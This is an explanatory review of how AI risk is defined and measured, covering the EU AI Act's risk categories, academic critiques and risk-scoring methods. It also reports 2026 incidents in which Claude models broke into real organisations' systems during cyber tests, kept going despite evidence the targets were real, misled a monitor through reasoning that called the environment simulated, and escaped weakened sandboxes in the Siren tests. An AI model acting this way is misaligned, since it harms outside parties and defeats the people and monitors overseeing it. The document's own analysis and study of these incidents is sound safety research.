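One objection is that the same assessors have to judge the strength of their own knowledge. The teams in early reliability exercises gave margins of error that were far too narrow, and they would probably have called their knowledge strong. An official also can't tell from a label such as "weak" how much extra caution to apply. Listing the assumptions behind a figure is more helpful. In another of Aven's examples, an investment looks safe only as long as oil costs $100 a barrel, and anyone can check that assumption by looking up the price of oil.

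## How does European law decide which AI systems are risky?

Anyone can look up the price of oil, but no table shows how much a worker's privacy is worth. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) nevertheless requires companies and officials to deal with risks to privacy, equality and other fundamental rights, as well as risks to health and safety. Article 3 defines risk much as an engineer would, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But legislators mostly didn't use this definition to decide which AI systems to regulate. They sorted AI into groups by other means:

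| Group | What puts AI in this group | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A list, which includes inferring workers' emotions | A ban, with some exceptions |
| High-risk products (Article 6(1)) | The AI is part of the safety equipment of a product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
| High-risk uses (Article 6(2)) | A list of uses in Annex III | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
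| Chatbots and content generators (Article 50) | What the system does | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | Very advanced capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of computing | Testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents |

Most other AI systems face few duties or none. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks.

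### From injuries to rights

Kusche (2024) asked how European legislators defined the harms of AI, and what changed when they added systemic risk late in the negotiations. She compared the European Commission's original draft of April 2021 with the versions the member states and the European Parliament wanted, and with the final agreement. Her sources included a four-column table of these texts that a journalist made public in January 2024. She also read two documents the original draft relied on, expert ethics guidelines from 2019 and a Commission white paper from 2020.

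Kusche was looking for changes in the basic idea of risk, so she paid less attention to exact legal wording. She organised her reading around three questions from Luhmann's theory of communication: how people relate the present to the future, what they are talking about, and who decides and who is affected. This method can show how legislators described risk, but not how regulators would apply the Act, which was not yet in force. Kusche left that to later research.

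Her main observation is that legislators extended risk regulation much further than they had for nuclear power or genetic engineering. Now that systemic risk has been added, the AI Act in principle covers any kind of harm.

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to evaluate its packers and recommend some of them for promotion. Annex III lists this use as high-risk. If a shelf falls on a packer and breaks her arm, she is injured whatever a court later decides. But the software restricts her privacy from the day her employer switches it on, and that restriction may be lawful. Courts ask whether an interference with a fundamental right serves a legitimate purpose, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the interference is disproportionate. Whether the software harms her rights therefore depends on a later judgement, and anyone estimating the probability of that harm has to take that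 judgement into account.

Parts of this can still be measured. If the software recommends 40% of the men and 30% of the women, anyone can calculate that the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's. Whether this is unlawful discrimination depends partly on whether the employer can justify the criteria. A lawyer could estimate a 70% chance that a court would rule against the employer, and if she made hundreds of forecasts, someone could check how well calibrated they were. But her forecasts would be about court rulings, so they would miss any violation that courts fail to recognise.

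### Three paradoxes

Kusche argues that legislators used fundamental rights for three purposes at once, and that each use leads to a paradox.

Her paradox about law starts from Luhmann's idea that law lets people keep relying on a norm even after somebody has broken it. For example, a packer whose manager secretly films the changing room still has a right to privacy. Legislators treat such rights as a fixed standard that the evaluation software has to meet. But they also say the software might damage these rights, and give that as the reason for a new law. So the standard is itself uncertain, even though it is supposed to make the future more certain.

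Kusche concedes that this is less paradoxical than it looks, because fundamental rights are abstract principles and legislators can protect them with more specific rules. Laws against theft, for example, protect property because thieves threaten it. In practice, though, a company told to respect its packers' privacy learns little about how closely it may monitor them.

The paradox about values is more serious. Older risk regulation at least tried to separate risk assessment from risk evaluation. The packers' software, however, puts political values themselves at risk. To call it high-risk, somebody has to decide that the packers' privacy and equal treatment matter enough, compared with the employer's freedom to run the warehouse, to justify special rules. That decision is already a risk evaluation, so politicians have no earlier, neutral assessment to evaluate.

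Kusche adds that politicians can normally put one value aside and return to it after the next election. If AI did lasting damage to privacy, a temporary choice of efficiency over privacy might become permanent.

Her remaining paradox is that legislators want people to trust AI systems because the systems respect fundamental rights, but people need to trust them only because the systems might violate those rights. Article 82 covers systems that present a risk even though they comply with the whole Act.

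In this form, the argument would also apply to bridges. Engineers inspect bridges because bridges can fall, and although an inspected bridge can still fall, the inspection gives drivers a better reason to trust it. Kusche makes a stronger point about who does the trusting. An employer can decline to buy software it distrusts, but the software still evaluates a packer who distrusts it. In Luhmann's terms, the software is a danger to her and not a risk, so a certificate that reassures the employer gives her no choice.

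### A list, a comparison and a threshold

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Kusche finds none of the entries implausible, but she points out that they don't follow from any rule. A use is either on the list or not, and legislators attached no estimate of how probable or severe the harm would be.

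Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use in one of these areas if its risk is "equivalent to or greater than" that of the uses already listed. Kusche objects that there is no method for determining equivalence. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, but they have no assigned weights. They include how many people the system could affect, how easily someone could reverse its decisions, what benefits it brings, and whether people can realistically opt out. The last of these is close to Kusche's point about the packer.

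Suppose the Commission wanted to add software that prices car insurance, and compared it with software that prices health insurance, which is already on the list. The car insurance software might affect twice as many people, but overcharging might harm each of them less, and they could switch insurers more easily. Its total harm would be greater only if the harm to each person were more than half as bad. Surveys could measure how many people each insurer overcharges and by how much, but someone would still have to decide how bad a costly car policy is compared with unaffordable health cover.

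Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk group if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify. The exemption would not cover the packers' software, because it never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. The company that supplies the system initially decides whether it is exempt.

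For general-purpose models the law uses a number, but it isn't a measure of harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters, this gives

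$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

if it trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The second model is probably slightly more capable, but nothing about its dangers changes abruptly between the two.

The threshold is objective in the sense that two engineers with the same training records will agree on which side a model falls. As a guide to harm it is indirect, because computing is a proxy for capability and capability is only one of the things that determine how much damage people do with a model. The law allows for this to some extent. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. (Some researchers would prefer thresholds for the risk itself.)

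### Does a legal category need a measurement?

A defender of the Act could agree with nearly all of this but deny that it counts against the Act. Laws often draw lines without measuring each case. A driver just over a speed limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, and some seventeen-year-olds would vote more wisely than some forty-year-olds. Legislators accept these mistakes because a simple rule is easy to apply and lets people know in advance how it applies to them.

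Regulators also have a practical reason for sorting things into rough groups. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when politicians wanted to concentrate limited resources on the worst problems and leave other businesses alone. A regulator can use a rough ranking to choose which warehouse to inspect first. Fry criticizes applying this approach to AI, partly because she thinks the probability and impact of some harms cannot be calculated. But this is arguably a reason to use a list of risky uses, since legislators can list a use without calculating either.

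Another advantage of a political list is that people can see it and argue about it. During the negotiations, the Commission, the Parliament and the member states openly disagreed about what belonged in Annex III. A trade union that wants another kind of workplace software on the list knows which politicians to lobby. If the decision were based on a formula with forty inputs, the union might need a statistician to work out which part it disagreed with.

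These replies are good, but they defend the Act as a set of political decisions, and Kusche objects largely that it looks like an objective measurement of risk. Unlike the Act, speed limits don't come with a definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and nobody has to show that 50 kilometres an hour is "equivalent" to another hazard. She also doubts that everyone can contest the choices on equal terms, because the interests differ greatly in power. A large software company can follow a technical negotiation for years, but a group of packers would find that difficult.

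### Did the value choices disappear into standards?

Kusche predicted that the most important choices would be hidden from view. Under Article 9, a company that sells a high-risk system must estimate its risks and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to specify how to do this, and a company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to have complied.

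Suppose the packers' software wrongly gives a low rating to 2% of full-time staff and 4% of part-time staff, most of whom are mothers. The software would pass a standard that set a maximum error rate of 5% for everybody, but fail one that required equal error rates. A third standard could require the company to choose its own limit and write it down. Each option ranks accuracy, equality and cost differently, but all three would look like technical instructions. Kusche expected standards bodies to make such choices implicitly, and thought the choices would be hard to reverse once companies had built their products around them.

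It is too early to test this, because the standards are late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules days before most of them were due to apply. The rules for Annex III uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk products to August 2028. Legislators blamed missing standards and guidance, and national authorities that did not yet exist. This supports part of Kusche's argument, since it suggests that companies could not easily work out their obligations from the Act alone. But legislators also wanted to reduce companies' costs, so the delay doesn't only reflect how much depends on the standards.

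Because of the new dates, equally risky systems can also face different rules. If a company puts its evaluation software on the market in November 2027, private employers can keep using it under the old conditions until its design changes significantly. An identical program that first goes on sale in January 2028 has to meet all the requirements.

Guidance on the high-risk category was also late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that it was due by 2 February 2026 and appeared in May, as a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open to public comment until 23 June. The consultation is some evidence against the idea that officials would settle everything out of public view, although companies with lawyers can more easily comment on three technical documents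 in about a month.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted with comments from AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four systemic risks in particular: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Large-scale discrimination isn't one of the four, though companies also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

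This is an open ranking of values, because anyone can read the list and ask why discrimination isn't on it. The decision about how much risk to accept is less open. Each company defines its own levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable, so two companies could both follow the Code and accept different chances of the same disaster.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that they have "limited legal effect". The Commission still has to publish its view of whether a code is adequate.

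Legislators made some of their value choices in 2026 very openly. They banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. They named the rights they were protecting, acknowledged restricting freedom of expression, and explained why they thought the restriction was justified. They didn't estimate how many victims there would be. But a general image generator falls under the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Since adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, engineers will strongly influence how much abuse the law tolerates.

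Other changes narrowed what companies have to do. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as safety equipment, unless its failure would endanger someone. Employers must now "support" their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to try to ensure it was sufficient.

The change to the exemptions best fits Kusche's worry. A company that considers its system exempt under Article 6(3) has to enter it in a European database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amending law, would have abolished this duty. Legislators kept it but shortened the entry. The company still has to say which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. It keeps the full assessment in its own files, and the authorities can ask to see it. As Kusche feared, a value choice has become harder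 for the public to see, though it is now in company records rather than in a technical standard.

### What calling something a risk takes for granted

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the American law professor Kaminski focused more on legislators' decision to treat AI harms as risks than on how they measure those risks. Writing in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, she compared it with several American laws and proposals.

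She argues that risk regulators usually assume people will use a technology and then try to fix it. In the warehouse, they would ask how to make the evaluations more accurate, not whether managers should use software to evaluate people at all. The Act is a partial exception because it bans some uses of AI. For example, an employer generally may not use AI to infer its packers' emotions, however accurate the system is.

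Risk regulation also favours harms that are easy to count, and it looks at populations instead of individuals. A 2% error rate is easier to report than a packer's humiliation at being ranked by a machine. If the software benefits most people, the average may not show the few it treats badly.

Kaminski also warns that experts can make policy while appearing to do science. For example, American regulators once had to use animal experiments to decide how much of a suspect chemical to allow in food. They used a safety factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but reflected a decision about how cautious to be. Kusche expected the same process in AI standards, and the example shows that the worry extends beyond fundamental rights.

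Finally, risk regulation rarely compensates people when it fails. Kaminski found it odd that the draft Act, which was meant to protect human rights, gave no rights to the individuals affected. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, in many cases, demand an explanation of a decision. But a packer who loses a promotion because of faulty software still has to seek compensation under other laws.

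Much of this criticism would survive even if everyone agreed that the software misjudged exactly 2% of packers.

### "Objective truth" in Washington

American federal policy took a different tone in July 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, his administration demanded that AI systems be free from ideological bias and "designed to pursue objective truth rather than social engineering agendas".

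Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, treat these policies as a reason to make risk assessments more objective too. The inference is weak because the policies concern what a model tells its users, not how anyone estimates the harm it might do. A model could answer history questions accurately even if its owner's risk assessment was little more than a guess. The policies also involve value choices. Officials who make "ideological bias" the risk object have to decide which answers are biased, and on a disputed moral question they can't do that by checking the facts alone.

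Murphy and Matthews's proposal doesn't depend on this leap, however, and it deals with a real problem. Companies commonly rate the likelihood and impact of an AI risk from 1 to 5, largely by intuition, and the people doing the rating may want a low score because a high one could delay their project. Murphy and Matthews break the two ratings down into 64 factors that an assessor can check against evidence. For example, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias and how often it has caused incidents, rather than how likely biased results are.

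As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises by one for every relevant factor. They then suggest calculating

$$\text{risk score} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{impact} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{control effectiveness}}{5}\right)$$

where control effectiveness is also a rating from 1 to 5. In their example, a system that might leak sensitive data has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable. These three factors raise its impact rating to 4. Suppose the packers' software has the same impact rating, two factors that raise its likelihood to 3, and controls rated 3. Its score is then 3 × 4 × 0.4, or 4.8.

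If the assessor rates the controls at 5, the formula gives a score of zero, however likely and harmful a leak would otherwise be. No real control removes a risk entirely, so a company that used the formula mechanically could reduce the score for its worst risk to zero with one generous rating.

The score also depends on how the list is divided into factors. If it had separate factors for the number of employees and the number of job applicants, instead of one for the number of users, the impact rating could rise to 5 and the score to 6. Each factor adds one point, so having many users counts exactly as much as holding very sensitive data. Somebody who cares more about privacy would weight them differently. Murphy and Matthews let assessors adjust the ratings, but every adjustment brings back some of the personal judgement they want to reduce.

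They accept that nobody can eliminate such judgement, and say that doing so would be undesirable anyway. Their factors also include "materiality", meaning whether a harm matters enough to the organisation, its regulators and others to justify action. Such an assessment could record the packers' lost promotions mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

The method could plausibly make assessments more objective in the sense of agreement, because two assessors who check the same documents for the same factors should differ less than two who rely on intuition. It could also improve detachment, because a manager who wants a low score would have to deny something that a colleague can look up. The scores would still depend on values, because people have to choose the factors and decide how much weight to give each one.

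Murphy and Matthews have not yet tested the method in practice, so the accuracy of its scores is unknown. Nobody can check the calibration of a score of 4.8 directly, because it isn't a probability. But a company could score 200 systems, wait two years and count the incidents. If the fifty systems with the highest scores had caused no more harm than the fifty with the lowest, close agreement among the assessors would matter little.

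## What is the risk object when an AI system is involved?

A company that wants to count the incidents its AI systems cause has to decide which incidents those are. Suppose the warehouse's evaluation software gives a packer a low rating and she misses a promotion. The personnel records had credited some of her work to a colleague, and her manager approved the software's recommendation without reading it. At least five things could be the risk object, Hilgartner's term for whatever somebody identifies as the source of a harm:

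| Risk object | What an investigator would measure | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often it misjudges each group of staff | The supplier's engineers |
| The supplier | How it tests its products and handles complaints | Its directors, or a regulator |
| The employer | How many promotions depend on the ratings | The employer |
| The manager | How often he approves a wrong rating | The manager |
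| The personnel records | How often they credit the wrong person | Whoever keeps them |

All five may have contributed to the same lost promotion. But an investigator who tested only the model might find nothing wrong with it, because it correctly rated the records it received. A company that blamed the manager would send him for training and record no AI incident.

### Claude on the open internet

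In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all. The tests were exercises in breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

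In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as people intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. On this account, the main risk object was the misconfigured test. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, and had already described OpenAI's case as more about containment than about an attacker.

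Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It added a fourth incident and concluded that the configuration error had exposed a second failure, in the models' own conduct. Its main concern was Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it. Investigators reran the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

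Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These experiments are useful because they change one suspected cause and hold the others constant. If Mythos 5 had behaved as it did only because of an honest mistake about the network, better evidence should have stopped it sooner. The experiments also give a reason not to take a model's stated beliefs at face value, which Anthropic admitted it had done in July. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors had the same weakness. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated.

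The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still says that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This is true, but a model can behave recklessly on an open network without deciding to break out. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as blaming both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned". A separate case also counts against blaming only the configuration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

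### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that the AI Act's definition of risk isn't enough for working out how to reduce a risk. To consider several causes together, they divide risk into three components, following research on natural disasters. The hazard is the source of the potential harm, such as a volcano. The exposure is whoever and whatever it could reach, and the vulnerability is how susceptible they are to it. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but officials can forbid building near it or prepare shelters. With technology, people can sometimes remove the hazard itself, as several countries did by banning asbestos.

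In the Claude incidents, the hazard was the model's readiness to attack, the exposure came from the open connection, and the vulnerability was weak security at the organisations it reached. Anthropic could retrain the model, and Anthropic and Irregular could seal off the test. The organisations could have protected their systems better, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part.

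Each component needs a different measurement. The whole chain of events occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. To study the hazard separately, Anthropic simulated an exercise that a model could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, the models that treated the environment as simulated were right this time.

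Suppose the rates are accurate and isolation fails in 100 of every 100,000 runs of such an exercise. Mythos 5 would then do severe harm in 82 of those 100. Replacing it with a model that behaves like Opus 5 would reduce this to 31, while keeping Mythos 5 and halving the isolation failures would reduce it to 41. Both measures reduce harm, so it would be odd to insist that only one addresses the real cause. But better isolation does not help a user who deliberately connects the model to the internet, so that user has more reason to treat the model's conduct as the risk object.

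### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and to "these criminals". Within days, American investigators had named a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Others blamed AI, but they meant different AI systems. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, complained in an interview that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*). In his account, the risk object is the attackers' tools.

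Binance's later report described a different role for AI. It lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own internal AI tools, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the staff. (Vibe coding means having an AI system write software from plain-language instructions.)

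The security executive Ori Segal disagreed with Zhao about whose AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the victim's AI was the new element, not the attackers'. The attackers used Binance's internal AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers, and he says no other step required a model. Yet his advice has little to do with AI. He tells people never to run a stranger's code on a work computer, and tells companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report having done so during an interview for another job. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to worry about fake interviews, but the advice seems sensible anyway.

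Anyone keeping a register of losses caused by AI would have to decide whether to enter $6.3 billion for this theft or nothing. One test is whether the thieves would have succeeded without the internal tool. Removing the tool might have prevented the whole loss, unless they could easily have reached the same computers another way, in which case it would have saved nothing. Segal's list of steps doesn't show whether they had another way in. A security team deciding how much access to give its own AI tools should probably study the case either way, but an economist adding up the damage AI does could badly overstate the total by including it.

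The object at risk also depends on who pays for the loss. Binance promised to cover every loss from its own funds. If it keeps that promise, the company loses $6.3 billion, less whatever it recovers, and the harm to its customers is mainly some anxious days without access to their money.

### A company as the risk object

Both of these disputes were about particular failures, but a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, treated a whole company as the risk object. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

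Anthropic had said in the September assessment that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and that this was one reason it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". This makes the speed of the whole industry the risk object, which changes who has to act. A dangerous company can slow down by itself, but slowing a race also requires action from the company's rivals and probably from governments.

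Evidence could in principle help here. Stopping Anthropic would remove little of the hazard if other companies would build the same systems just as soon without it, but more if its models make rivals hurry. However, nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without Anthropic.

Anthropic has provided better evidence that a company's commercial choices affect how its models behave. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, although that version had done slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and says it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, the company was unsure about the tasks' quality and had weak evidence that they made the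 model lazy, so it was not simply putting sales before safety. Still, someone who blames the model has to explain why the people who trained it are not also responsible.

Calling Anthropic unsafe also requires either a comparison with other companies or a limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic could be more careful than every rival and still run risks that nobody should run. A business choosing between suppliers needs to know how they compare, and a government deciding whether to license any of them needs a limit. Anthropic's account of its own models is not enough for either purpose. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with wide access to its records and staff.

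### What AI might threaten

In these cases most people could agree, at least roughly, on what was under threat. It is harder to agree when listing AI's worst risks in advance. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations to help them. It selects risks by considering existing lists of AI risks, the motives of people who might cause harm, and the "objects at risk", a term Boholm and Corvellec also use.

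Their list grew as they took more of these objects into account. The first version, in November 2024, was about people misusing a model's advanced capabilities, for example to make biological weapons. After a workshop and comments from outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. These additions change what has to be measured. Before release, a laboratory can test whether a model gives useful answers about weapons, but not how many people will be unfairly refused a job, because that depends on which employers use the model and what they do with its answers.

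Their definition of intolerable risk also covers severe harm from "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", so someone has to decide whose judgment of "unwelcome" counts. If chatbots made millions of people less religious, many bishops would call that a severe harm, while many atheists would call it progress. A survey could show how many people had changed their minds, but it couldn't show whether the change was a severe harm.

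Raman and colleagues don't set the red lines, and say they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon. They also warn that testing what a model can do doesn't replace estimating risk, and can conceal a decision about how much risk to accept. If a developer withholds only models that score above 50% on a test of weapons knowledge, it has accepted whatever risk comes with a model that scores 49%, perhaps without estimating it.

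Other researchers use the phrase "AI risk" for very different relationships. *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate*, a 2026 review in *AI and Ethics*, examined what the phrase means and excluded texts that list AI's dangers without at least briefly discussing what makes something a risk. Its supplementary materials list the 81 remaining texts, including Kusche's and Kaminski's articles. One of the others is about AI procurement projects in the United Arab Emirates' public sector, where the worry is presumably that a project will fail. Another classifies global catastrophes. Adding up "AI risk" across two such studies would make no sense, even if both had measured it well.

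### The dispute over extinction

An earlier statement from the Center for AI Safety, which Zanotti and colleagues quote, declared in 2023 that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Here the object at risk is everybody, and the risk object is usually a future AI system that people can't control. (Some forecasters put a number on the chance of this.)

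Critics argue that this choice of risk object directs power and attention to the wrong places. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives examples of its influence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic harms from AI, which the state's governor rejected in 2024. Critics cited in the paper say the money and regulators' time spent on this subject would be better spent on present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

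These examples show that politicians took up the idea, but not that other harms got less attention as a result. The European evidence is mixed. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers present-day decisions, while the later Code of Practice gives loss of human control more prominence than discrimination. A researcher could test the critics' claim more directly by counting how many people regulators assign to each problem and checking whether those numbers changed after 2023.

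Bareis and colleagues also doubt that the hazard is well supported. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (a separate set from the 81 above) and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or its awareness of its own mortality, neither of which anyone knows how to observe. They think futures with dangerous AI can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and institutions are building AI into society now.

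This is a fair criticism of those papers, but a conclusion can be true even if many of the papers that defend it are bad. These papers also may not contain the best arguments for taking extinction seriously. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their search left these out. They also ran the search in September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026.

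Defenders reply that the hazard is real whoever gains from naming it. They are right that who gains doesn't determine whether it is real. Shops that sold "BPA-free" bottles profited from parents' fear of BPA, but their profits aren't evidence either way about what BPA does to infants. Still, a motive is a good reason to check a claim, and AI companies have mixed motives. Calling their future products dangerous may make the products sound impressive, but it also invites regulation. Anthropic describes the incidents of 2026 as "valuable warning shots" and says that misalignment in more capable systems could cause more extreme harm, while it continues to build and sell such systems.

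Both sides can support their view with accurate descriptions of those incidents. A defender can point out that Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that it was attacking real systems, and that Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A critic can point out that Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything. The critic can add that the causes included a misunderstanding between two companies and a preference for a more usable product, the kind of causes Bareis and colleagues want people to study.

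Analysing the risk object helps to explain why people argue so hard over which description of the danger comes first. If the danger is a future system, the people who test and train models become the main experts, whereas competition lawyers and trade unions have at least as much relevant expertise if it is corporate power. The analysis can also show that the two dangers are compatible, since a company with too much power today might also build something uncontrollable in ten years, and its power might be the reason nobody stopped it.

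Studying risk objects can't settle whether an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone. That causal claim is true or false regardless of which risk object politicians prefer. Nobody can confirm it by waiting for the outcome, but people can investigate its steps now, such as whether models act against their instructions, whether they can get out of a secured environment, and whether the people in charge would notice in time to shut them down.

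## What do tests and forecasts of AI risk measure?

Estimating risk from a test requires knowing what an AI model does in the test, what it would do in ordinary use, and how much harm that would cause. Testers have watched models in millions of runs, but they know much less about how the same models would behave for customers, and even less about the harm that would result.

Suppose a programming assistant deletes files that its instructions protect in 1% of tests. Customers may give it easier tasks than the testers did, so its rate in use might be 0.1%. If customers run it a million times a month, it would delete protected files 1,000 times, and the damage would depend mostly on how many of those customers keep backups. The testers measured only the 1% rate, and repeating the test would make that figure more precise without showing how many customers keep backups.

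### The weakened sandbox

Companies often run AI models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what Claude models do when a flaw in the sandbox lets them reach outside it. In the test, called Siren, a model gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Anthropic built 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The instructions may stress that the task is urgent, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what is outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the faulty one to protect real systems.

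Anthropic distinguishes between a model reaching outside its boundary, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which it calls misaligned. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the slightly older 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were between 0.6% and 1.6%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives another figure from Anthropic's tests at release. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. One could therefore accurately say that Mythos 5.2 crosses the boundary in at least a fifth of cases, in about 3%, or in about 1%, depending on the measure.

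The newer models did far better than Mythos 5 on both measures of use. This is good evidence that behaviour in tests changed, because the tests used the same kind of temptation. The percentages are less informative, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and switched off the safeguards it normally sells with the models.

When Anthropic described the sandbox to the models and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, they reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes and an automatic check on each command. With all these safeguards in place, Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, and the rates of five other models fell to zero. Anthropic warns that none of these rates is a probability of real-world harm. To estimate that probability, Anthropic would need to know how many customers have faulty sandboxes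 and how many write careful instructions.

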